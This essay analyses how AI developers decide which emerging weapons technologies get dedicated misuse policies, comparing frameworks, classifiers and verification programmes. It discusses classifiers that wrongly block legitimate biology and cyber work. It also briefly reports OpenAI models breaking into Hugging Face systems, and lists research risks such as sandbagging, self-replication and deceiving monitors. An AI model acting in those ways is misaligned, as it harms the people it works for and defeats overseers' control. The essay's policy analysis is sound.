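# How AI developers should decide which emerging technologies deserve their own misuse policy

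## What it means for a technology to have its own misuse policy

Companies that build large AI models publish rules on how customers may use them. These usage policies forbid activities such as fraud, harassment, malware and weapons-making, often in a line or two each. For a few dangers, the companies do more. With biological weapons, the standard example, developers test new models for the ability to help with them, run detectors for requests about them, and hire specialists to manage both the tests and the detectors.

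A hazard category is a named danger for which a developer keeps dedicated rules, tests, detectors or staff beyond its general ban on misuse. Promotion is the decision to move a technology from the general rules into a category of its own. Most large developers have already promoted biological weapons and cyberattacks. The remaining candidates include drone swarms (groups of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another, so that one operator can direct many), counter-satellite weapons (anything built to jam, damage or destroy satellites) and directed-energy weapons (lasers and microwave beams that disable a target without a projectile). All three usually count as conventional weapons, meaning weapons that are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN).

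### Biological weapons, layer by layer

A developer can name a danger in seven places: a clause in the usage policy, an evaluation, a threshold in a safety framework, a classifier, a detailed internal policy, a verified-access programme, and a specialist's job description. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names biological weapons in all seven and has published a fair amount about how these measures work and their drawbacks.

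Writing the prohibition is the easy part of a misuse policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from designing, producing, acquiring or deploying biological weapons, and from altering biological agents to make them more lethal or harder to detect. If the company suspects a breach, it can warn the user, slow the account down or close it. But a written prohibition can't sort requests as they arrive or show whether the model would be useful to someone making a weapon.

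Developers find out what a model can do in a given field by running structured tests called evaluations. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic had experts try to get dangerous help from the model, ran automated tests, and held a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts, according to its launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*.

Such tests try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Developers define "without it" differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021 as the baseline, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic, explaining its biology safeguards, refers to capabilities that a malicious actor could not find anywhere else. A model's uplift over the tools of 2021 stays the same however many rivals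 appear. If the baseline is whatever else is available today, uplift shrinks with every comparable release, and a danger could stop qualifying for its own category even though it is no less dangerous.

A developer's safety framework sets out which severe risks it tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use CBRN weapons. A higher one is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Mythos 5.1 was more capable in biology than its predecessor but did not reach the next threshold, so Anthropic released it with existing safeguards.

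The main one of those safeguards is the classifier, a model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those of a given kind. When the biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill. Requests are hard to classify because of dual use, which means that the same knowledge, tool or material serves both civilian and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. A vaccine laboratory's request can look identical to one from someone posing as a vaccine laboratory.

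Anthropic blocked almost all biology at launch. In August 2026, a narrower version cut these biology reroutings by about 85% in the company's testing, removing interventions that Anthropic had come to regard as unnecessary. Anthropic published no matching figure for harmful requests that get past the new version, only an assurance that it still "generally" triggers on them. By the company's account, the alternative to the overly broad first version was to hold the model back from everybody for weeks or months, including people who never ask about biology.

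The improvement came from revising the internal policy, which defines in detail what the hazard category covers. Anthropic calls this document the classifier's constitution. Staff rewrote it to exempt benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, built new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. None of this required a new clause in the public policy. Developers define hazard categories mostly in documents that customers don't read.

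Even the narrower restrictions blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made Fable 5 useless for professional drug development. Anthropic therefore developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The programme gives vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for their field. Vetting takes labour. For an earlier set of safeguards in 2025, Anthropic staff checked by hand whether each exempted user's organisation was legitimate, complied with company policy and protected information well. OpenAI has a similar scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and concedes in its description that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

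A misuse policy needs someone responsible for it. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Biological Safety Research Scientist* asks for a doctorate in a life science or equivalent experience. The duties include studying how the safety systems perform on real traffic, designing stress tests, and contributing to public documents about each model. The scientist is also expected to monitor emerging technologies for new risks, which bears directly on deciding which technologies need their own policy. This makes spotting new problems in biology part of someone's job, while a technology with nobody in that role depends on someone happening to notice it. The advertisement is evidence of what the company wants done, not of what gets done.

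The layers depend on one another. A classifier is only as good as the internal policy behind it, and its mistakes create demand for verified access. The threshold justifies imposing the classifier on paying customers, and only evaluations can show whether a model has reached it. A developer that announced "a classifier for drone swarms" would therefore be committing itself, knowingly or not, to most of the other layers.

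### What a general ban leaves out

One line of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) covers laser weapons by banning "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons". OpenAI monitors for breaches, and a customer who asks for help building a laser weapon may lose access. But the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no tier for lasers or any other conventional weapon, so no threshold requires OpenAI to find out whether a new model makes such weapons easier to build.

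Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as posing an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment. A model that was very good at coordinating armed drones would pass, because no listed level concerns drones. The framework, which is designed to stop dangerous releases, would not apply to that model, though Google's other safety practices would.

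A general clause is also open to interpretation. Sarah Shoker's *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* describes a case from February 2026 in which OpenAI's open models turned spoken commands into digital ones in a US military trial of drone swarms. A spokesperson said that any such use would have to comply with the usage policy. Whether it did depends on whether providing a voice interface inside a weapon system counts as helping build the weapon, and the policy can be read either way. Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, thinks the policy is deliberately vague so that the leadership can decide later. Whether or not she is right, a company would answer this question in a detailed internal policy, and the public has not seen one for drones.

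Many arrangements are possible between a bare ban and the full set of layers. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits arming drones by name, but the two verification programmes it mentions are for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Drones and powerful lasers are also dual use, and elsewhere the policy treats them as ordinary machinery. A customer may let Claude control them if a qualified person can watch and stop the equipment and if independent limits keep it within safe bounds.

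Conversely, a safety framework can name a risk without providing a working test for it. OpenAI lists radiological and nuclear weapons in its governance framework, but the two upper tiers for CBRN describe only biological and chemical threats. The company explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The framework also lists harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and has not worked out tiers for it.

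### What developers name today

Usage policies differ widely on weapons. Anthropic's weapons section is among the most detailed. It took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* from the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Google provides much less detail. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no weapons clause, only bans on facilitating terrorism, violence and illegal goods, and its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* covers weapons in half a sentence.

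Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* draws on US law to define some prohibited uses. These include anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export rules for military goods, or to two statutes on biological and chemical weapons. The policy covers the Llama 4 models, while developers who use Meta's newer Model API are subject to separate terms, which Meta updated on 5 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The current document for the framework column is Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. In April 2026, Meta expanded it to include loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or shut down a model.

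For xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, the table compares safety frameworks only.

| Developer | Weapons wording in the usage policy | Dangers named in the safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One line banning weapons development, procurement or use, "including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (20 November 2026) | Governance framework (undated): cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control. Preparedness Framework (version 2, listed by METR, December 2025): biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
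| Anthropic | Six clauses, covering among other things explosives, targeting and fire-control software, arming drones, evading export controls, and CBRN (12 November 2026) | CBRN, cyber operations, autonomous AI research (version 2.2, listed by METR, December 2025) |
| Google | No weapons clause in the general policy (17 December 2024); app guidelines bar "guides for building weapons" (undated) | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment (17 April 2026) |
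| Meta | Llama 4: military and warfare uses, items under ITAR and two weapons statutes, guns (undated) | Chemical and biological, cybersecurity, loss of control (April 2026) |
| xAI | Not compared | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control (listed by METR, December 2025) |
| Mistral | Not compared | Not among the twelve developers with a published framework in METR's count (December 2025) |
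| Chinese developers | Not compared | None among the twelve in METR's count (December 2025) |

The entries in the middle column vary widely, while those in the right-hand column are nearly uniform. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, eleven name biological threats in some form, and none names drones, missiles or any other conventional weapon. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise found an emerging consensus on CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

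That agreement is weaker evidence than twelve independent judgements would be, because developers read and cite one another's frameworks, and the larger ones are now subject to the same laws in California and the European Union. The size of the harm also doesn't fully explain the list. OpenAI's governance framework classifies a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a conventional weapon can do that.

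### The price of a category and the price of a gap

Each new category requires specialist staff, test development and outside contracts. For biology, Anthropic has also paid rewards to people who find ways around its safeguards, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of a breach. The greatest burden of a new category, however, may be the legitimate work that its safeguards block. This happened in cybersecurity as well as biology. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic's classifiers wrongly blocked harmless requests 60% less often than before, partly because the company decided to let users look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier rules had prohibited. Anthropic had to learn where to draw the line while the safeguards were in use, and customers had legitimate work blocked in the meantime. A developer that gave drone swarms their own misuse policy should expect agricultural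 and rescue-drone engineers to have the same problem.

The downside of a missing category is harder to see. Biologists complain when they are blocked, and a company can count how often its classifier fires. Without a classifier or a test, the company gets no complaints and has nothing to count, so it may be unable to tell a danger that is doing real harm from one that is doing none. This pushes developers towards leaving their policies as they are, for reasons that have little to do with whether a new category is warranted.

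Meta's framework has a separate category for outcomes that might be catastrophic and deserve investigation now, but that need more research before the company can measure them or set a threshold. When experts at its workshops identify a new catastrophic outcome, Meta designs a test for it. A technology can therefore get some attention well before it gets a classifier. Google says only that it continues to assess whether other domains belong in its framework.

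People hold roughly four views on when a technology should get its own misuse policy. The first is that a technology deserves one only if its misuse could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, which OpenAI judges using five criteria. The second is that developers should act on the first credible signs of misuse, well before anyone expects a catastrophe. Anthropic's successive weapons clauses are closer to this view. The third is that developers should ban building weapons with any technology, and stop trying to keep a list of technologies. The fourth is that developers should follow lists that governments already maintain, such as those for export control.

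A company can belong to more than one of these groups, and OpenAI fits at least three. Its usage policy defines its weapons ban by purpose. Its Preparedness Framework, which contains the five criteria, has only three "tracked categories", the risk areas that OpenAI tests and sets thresholds for. Its governance framework, meant to comply with Californian and European law, has a different list, and OpenAI acknowledges there that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Contracts can add further restrictions. When OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks in 2026, one of its stated red lines was that its technology must not direct autonomous weapons, which is more specific than the weapons ban in its public usage policy.

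Shoker takes this as a sign that the companies have no coherent policy on military use. That may well be right for contracts and exceptions. A more charitable reading of the other layers is that some take far more effort to add or remove than others. OpenAI's changelog records fourteen revisions of its usage policy since February 2021, so a clause is easy to add or remove. A classifier backed by trained reviewers and an access programme is much harder to set up or withdraw. A developer could reasonably name drone swarms in its usage policy on thin evidence and still require strong evidence before building the rest.

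## The view that only potential catastrophes should be named

A developer doesn't have the resources to give every worrying technology its own tests, classifiers and specialists. On this view, it should reserve them for the few dangers that could cause vast, irreversible harm, and leave everything else to the general ban. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states this position most fully, explaining that the company set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

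Even one category can take a lot of computing power and staff time, and can delay development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. When the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts three teams, who are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, a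 late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next.

Some of that effort has little to do with misuse by customers. OpenAI models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and much of the new monitoring is meant to catch models acting without permission. A category for laser weapons would probably need far less monitoring. But resources are limited. OpenAI could not move all its research into the more secure environments at once and had to choose which projects went first.

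A short list can also cover threats it doesn't name. The first version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), described its categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe the company could reasonably envision. For example, a model that can run long operations without supervision would be useful in many kinds of attack, so a test for that ability gives some warning of attacks that nobody has listed. OpenAI also wanted to "go deep" in each category, using staff who knew the field and versions of the model tuned to be as dangerous as possible in it. It argued that safeguards made for one field reduce the need for broad ones that disrupt everyone.

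The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reviewed that version in *Scaling AI Safely* and agreed that such frameworks should cover only catastrophic risks, since developers have other policies for the rest. It added that thorough testing for the worst misuse might also reveal less serious kinds.

### OpenAI's five criteria

The version in force appears to be the second, dated 15 April 2025. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached a "Critical" threshold, but Astra reached one before the update. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September 2026, applying the 2025 thresholds and linking to the 2025 framework. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document. The plans OpenAI described concern safeguards in training and deployment,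 and it announced no change to the criteria for choosing categories.

The criteria rest on a definition of severe harm, which OpenAI sets at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2023, OpenAI had used the same sum of money but had put the human toll only at "many individuals". Under the 2025 framework, a capability becomes a tracked category if it creates a risk that is:

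- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the area contains a plausible threat model that would produce severe harm as defined.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of perpetrator or at that cost, using existing tools such as those of 2021.
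- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once when the outcome occurs, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

An old weapon can count as "net new" if a model puts it within reach of many more people, because the outcome includes who makes the weapon, on what scale and at what cost. States made biological weapons long before 2021, but it would be new for somebody with only basic technical training to be able to make one.

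For AI self-improvement, OpenAI compares a model's effect with the work of its own researchers in 2024, rather than using the 2021 baseline it uses elsewhere. The choice matters a great deal. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that with a 2021 baseline, the models of April 2025 would already have been very close to the threshold.

Because the baseline is fixed, a rival's release cannot remove a danger from the list, but it can still affect the safeguards. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it first judges that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival.

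Unlike the other criteria, "measurable" describes OpenAI's ability to test for a danger rather than how bad the danger is. It is included because a tracked category works through thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and the safeguards must then be in place during development as well. If OpenAI can't test whether a model has crossed either threshold, the category can't trigger these requirements.

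A danger could count as measurable even if the test for it is fairly weak. OpenAI runs automated tests first, then brings in experts or commissions laboratory studies if it needs more evidence. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum reader GreaterWrong, says the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves, and rates the tests in OpenAI's model reports as "a mixed bag".

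### The second tier, and who can change the list

Some capabilities that fail the criteria become what OpenAI calls research categories. These are capabilities that the company can't yet measure rigorously, or that cause no severe harm directly but could defeat the safeguards against something that does. The framework lists five:

- long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction;
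- sandbagging, or performing differently in tests from how the model performs in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources;
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the systems that monitor the model;
- helping people to make nuclear or radiological weapons.

For each research category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on tests and publish summaries where feasible. These categories have no High or Critical threshold, only a "potential response". For autonomous replication, the response is to promote it to a tracked category. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

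Changes to either tier go through the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The group reviews the research on each category and any proposed amendment to the framework, but it can only make recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and may do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI has committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year. Mowshowitz concluded that the decisions belong to the chief executive, whatever the procedure.

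It is easier to set up a process for judging proposals than to make sure that somebody makes them. In 2023, OpenAI gave its Preparedness team the job of looking for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified. The team had to make the case for any new category, with the evidence for and against, and send a monthly report to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. OpenAI left these duties out of the 2025 version of its framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times later reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes. Even if the team is intact, the current framework gives nobody the specific task of arguing for a new category.

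Mowshowitz regards the loss of "unknown unknowns" as one of the worst changes, because OpenAI now deals with such a danger by revising the framework after somebody has identified it. The 2023 version made unknown unknowns a category with a line on the scorecard. It is hard to see what that line would have measured, since the document contains sample tests for every other category but none for this one. Losing the monthly search for new dangers seems to matter more in practice, because the search didn't depend on having a threshold.

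### What OpenAI removed, and why

Between December 2023 and April 2025, OpenAI changed the name or status of every area on its list except cybersecurity.

| Area | December 2023 | April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked | Meets the criteria |
| Biological and chemical | Tracked, as part of CBRN | Tracked | Meets the criteria; biological tests take priority because the potential harm is greater |
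| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked, as part of CBRN | Research | Needs classified information to study; large physical barriers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Tracked | A distinct risk that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable |
| Long-range autonomy, autonomous replication | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Research | Threat models not mature enough |
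| Persuasion | Tracked | Neither tier | Does not fit the criteria |
| Unknown unknowns | On the scorecard | Neither tier | None in the change log |

OpenAI downgraded persuasion more than any other category. In 2023, it set the High threshold at content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which could dramatically affect elections, but sixteen months later it did not include persuasion even as a research category. Under the 2023 thresholds, a Critical model would be able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI had also outlined tests, such as whether a conversation with the model changed political beliefs more than a conversation with a person did, and had used persuasion as its worked example of how a High rating would hold up a release.

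OpenAI gave two reasons. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. It also said that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. It did not specify which criterion persuasion fails. The wording suggests it is severity, and the harm from a manipulated election is hard to express in deaths or dollars. Mowshowitz thought the only possible technical ground was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

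OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would still address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. In the terms of the previous section, persuasion no longer had its own evaluation or threshold, but it still had a clause in the usage policy and some detection.

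Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the company's downgrading of persuasion as a risk. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, said it ignored context, because persuasion may be extremely dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about developers giving a risk lower priority just as their models were getting close to it.

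The best defence came from an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn did not name. The researcher argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent risk than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. I find this more convincing than the company's own explanation.

A laboratory test can show that a model shifts opinions in one conversation, but that is weak evidence that the model could swing an election.

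Mowshowitz's main objection is that a model much more persuasive than those of 2025 could spread propaganda and convince people that there was nothing to undo. The harm from propaganda looks remediable because people can normally undo its effects once they notice them. By the time the harm from such a model met the criterion, it would be too late to start testing for it.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework that again lists persuasion, now under the name "harmful manipulation." OpenAI still believes that monitoring after release may work better than evaluation beforehand.

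The demotion of nuclear and radiological weapons is a different kind of case, because a nuclear weapon could clearly kill thousands. OpenAI's reasons concern two of the other criteria. The need for fissile material and specialised equipment makes it less plausible that a model's help would be decisive, and the secrecy around weapons design makes that help hard to measure. Mowshowitz objected to most of the other demotions but accepted this one as sensible prioritisation, though he was surprised that OpenAI and the government had not yet solved the secrecy problem. OpenAI removed the thresholds for these weapons but kept training its models to refuse dangerous requests about them, and kept testing the refusals.

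### How other developers choose

OpenAI credits Meta's earlier *Frontier AI Framework* with informing the criteria, and Mowshowitz traces "instantaneous or irremediable" to Meta. OpenAI's research categories also resemble Meta's separate category for catastrophes it can't yet measure.

Anthropic started with a general standard in the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As the Federation of American Scientists describes it, a model moved up a level if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with a world without language models, or if it showed low-level autonomous capabilities. The policy listed CBRN and cyber risks under misuse and did not include persuasion. Such a standard can cover a new weapon without being amended, but it leaves a lot to judgement. The Federation complained that reasonable people would disagree about what counts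 as a substantial increase, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said how much risk it would accept.

Google's framework lists its risk domains and allows for additions. OpenAI's governance framework draws on internal research, outside experts, industry bodies, governments and legal requirements. These procedures differ considerably but produced nearly uniform lists, so the lists may reflect the shared assumptions of the people applying the written criteria more than the criteria themselves.

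### What the criteria leave out

A capability must meet all five criteria to be tracked. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the rule the same way. A danger that could kill a hundred thousand people is not tracked if nobody knows how to test for it, and neither is one that is easy to test for but would kill five hundred.

Leaving out a danger because it can't be tested for is harder to justify. Mowshowitz proposes that OpenAI track such dangers anyway, judge each model qualitatively, and treat a suspected High capability as High. OpenAI already does something similar within its existing categories. It tightened security around Astra because it couldn't rule out a Critical capability, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had one. Yet uncertainty about a whole field keeps that field off the tracked list. This is partly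 excusable, because cyber tests gave OpenAI a specific reason to worry about Astra, whereas for an unmeasured field it would have to rely on expert opinion alone.

Harm from many small attacks is a more complicated case. The definition of severe harm has no time limit and doesn't require a single event, so small attacks could in principle add up. If people using a model's help killed ten others every week, the total would take almost four years to reach 2,000, and the police, legislators and the developer would have time to respond. Each death would be irreversible, but the campaign as a whole would be neither instantaneous nor beyond remedy, so on the natural reading it would not meet the last criterion. The governance framework has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, but they must come from one incident, so ten a week would never reach it.

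OpenAI is less strict about this in practice. It tracks cybersecurity partly because a model rated High could increase the volume of existing kinds of attack, and the harm from these would accumulate. For biological and chemical weapons, it also counts a rise in the frequency of terrorist attacks. If the company applied the same reasoning to conventional weapons, more of them might qualify than a literal reading of the criteria suggests.

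The Federation of American Scientists raises a version of the problem that no single developer could solve by changing its criteria. It compares AI with climate change, where the danger comes from companies' combined emissions. Each developer could correctly judge that its own model adds little to a large total risk. The Federation thinks this calls for public policy, and warns that voluntary frameworks may make governments feel less urgency to provide it.

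Supporters of a short list can reply that the tracked categories were meant to work alongside other safeguards. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures address many harms below the threshold, and the general ban on weapons applies however few people an attack would kill. This is a good answer for slow harms, because a developer that is looking for small attacks can see their number rising and has time to add a rule or a classifier before the total becomes enormous.

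The second tier is a weaker answer. Four of its five research categories concern what a model might do by itself or how it might defeat tests and safeguards. The fifth covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI had moved down from the tracked list. The tier could give an emerging weapon a threat model and a first attempt at a test, with much less work than full safeguards require, but OpenAI has not yet used it to move any weapon up from the general ban.

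## The view that a technology should be named at the first signs of misuse

People who favour early naming look first at what customers are already trying to do with a model, rather than at the harm a technology could do, which is where OpenAI's criteria begin. They think that if several customers want help with a kind of weapon, and the model can provide it, the developer should name that weapon in its rules and start building safeguards without first having to show that thousands of people could die.

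Anthropic comes closest to this view, though it has never set it out as a doctrine. Its nearest statement of the view is a remark in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which reports how well various models do at military tasks. Anthropic concedes there that its new weapons classifiers will be imperfect, because weapons engineering overlaps with civilian engineering, but says "it is better to implement something and iterate on it" than to leave the risk alone.

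### Why act before the harm is large

A developer often sees misuse before anyone else can. When someone uses an AI model to write weapon guidance software on a laptop, the police and intelligence agencies have little to notice until the weapon flies, but the model's developer has a record of the requests. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026), an article on a defence news site, reported that hostile actors were using American AI services despite the safeguards, and its source was Anthropic's own threat report.

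This advantage is limited because each company sees only its own customers, and no developer sees what people do with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. In Anthropic's tests, open-weight models from Chinese developers performed worse than the best closed models but still did some of the military tasks well.

The second argument is that safeguards like those for biology take a long time to build, so a developer that waits for proof of severe harm starts building them after the harm has occurred. Even the written policy changes slowly. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists the dates of the five versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and the last two gaps between versions were each about 14 months. If a new kind of misuse appears just after a revision, the policy might not name it for more than a year.

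Anthropic's argument for imperfect safeguards is a little hasty, because a company can also catch misuse without a classifier. Its investigators found and disrupted the weapons cases without a dedicated clause on drones. But a classifier can block a request as it arrives, while an investigation may end after the user has saved the code. The best reason to accept some early mistakes is that a wrongly blocked customer can regain access when the company improves the classifier, but nobody can take the code back from a weapons maker.

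### How Anthropic came to name drones

Anthropic's June 2024 usage policy covered weapons in one general item, in a section that also dealt with illegal drugs and human trafficking. It didn't mention biological or nuclear weapons, although the company's safety framework had listed CBRN risks since 2023. Anthropic added these weapons to the usage policy in September 2025. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) reproduces that wording, which Anthropic rewrote for November 2026.

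| Subject | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | Covered by the general item | High-yield explosives named | Explosives named, including improvised devices |
| CBRN weapons | Not named | Named, with precursors and changes that evade detection | Named, from design to planning their use, with critical technology such as enrichment |
| Delivery | Not named | Weaponisation and delivery processes | Delivery systems |
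| Drones and other unmanned platforms | Not named | Not named | Fitting weapons to them |
| Targeting and fire control | Not named in the weapons clause | Not named | Named, along with software and components for operating or testing weapons |
| Getting round controls | Not named | Regulatory controls | Regulatory controls, including licensing and export controls |

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains several of that year's changes but gives no reason for naming explosives or CBRN weapons in the weapons clause. The company added a section on computer attacks because AI agents were becoming more capable and because its first threat report, in March 2025, had described their misuse. It loosened its political rules because customers had complained that the old ones got in the way of research and civic education.

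The most likely explanation for naming CBRN weapons is that the usage policy was catching up with safeguards Anthropic already had. The news article *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* recounts that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, meant partly to stop the model from helping with such weapons. The inclusion of high-yield explosives is harder to explain, because the company's safety framework has no threshold for them. Someone at Anthropic evidently thought they belonged with CBRN weapons, but the company didn't publish the reasons.

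AI developers next looked for specialists. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic was hiring a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and that OpenAI had a similar job. Semafor cited the general worry that AI makes dangerous skills easier to acquire, but no particular incident. Anthropic was arguing with the US government about the use of Claude in war at the time, but the article does not connect the job with that argument.

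A second advertisement, Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), appeared on 21 August. The manager would be responsible for the company's conventional weapons policy, build threat models and evaluations, work with engineers on detection, and advise on difficult cases. The job covers every class of weapon, including autonomous systems that choose and attack targets without human authorisation. Applicants need experience at an organisation such as a military research laboratory or a weapons company, and should like problems with "no established playbook".

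Anthropic's advertisement gave examples of the risks, including models that write guidance code and people who turn dual-use platforms into weapons. Both closely resemble the misuse that Anthropic disclosed three weeks later. The advertisement mentions none of those cases, though Anthropic had probably found at least some of them by the time it was published.

On 10 September, the company said it had built new classifiers to block weapons requests "after identifying misuse of Claude in this domain". This was the first time it had given a direct reason for a measure on conventional weapons. It didn't say how many cases of misuse it had needed to see before acting, or how often the classifiers blocked civilian engineers by mistake.

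Anthropic published its military tests on the same day. They covered linking several social media accounts to one person, using people's photographs and posts to work out where they were, and writing flight software for simulated drones. Claude Mythos Preview located photographs with a median error of 37 kilometres. The best players of a location-guessing game had a median error of 151 kilometres on a similar but not identical task. The strongest models also wrote working software for the easier drone tasks.

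The company cited the misuse as evidence that the threat was real, and the tests as evidence of where the models were heading. It acknowledged that it hadn't measured uplift directly, and that people who want weapons still need materials and manufacturing equipment. OpenAI's "net new" criterion depends on what people could do without the model, so a company applying it could have looked at the same evidence and decided to wait.

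The clause itself came last. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, attributes the new version partly to patterns of misuse in weapons development, surveillance and influence operations over the previous year. 凤凰网's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Verge, adds that Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude to develop guidance or control software for weapons.

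Anthropic describes most of the update as clarification. That is plausible for drones, since an armed drone was already a system "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life" under the 2024 wording. The new wording matters most in disputed cases. Under the old clause, a customer who wrote only a targeting module could argue that software isn't a weapon. OpenAI's policy allowed a similar argument about the voice interface in the Pentagon's drone-swarm trial. Anthropic's current clause mostly rules out that argument because it covers software for operating a weapon, no matter who builds the rest.

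Anthropic also now needs less evidence to act against an individual customer. Rijo points out that the 2025 policy let the company restrict an account if it learned of a violation, while the 2026 policy lets it act on suspicion. At the same time, the company added milder responses, including a warning, and, importantly for civilian drone engineers, stated that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean the customer broke the rules.

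Conventional weapons now have most of the layers that biological weapons have: a clause, tests, classifiers, an internal policy and an advertised specialist job, though the advertisement doesn't show whether anyone was hired. Two layers appear to be missing. The safety framework that METR reviewed had no threshold for conventional weapons, so no score on the drone tests would have required the company to delay a release. Anthropic also names no verified-access programme for weapons-related engineering, so civilian customers blocked by the new classifiers have no obvious way to apply for looser ones.

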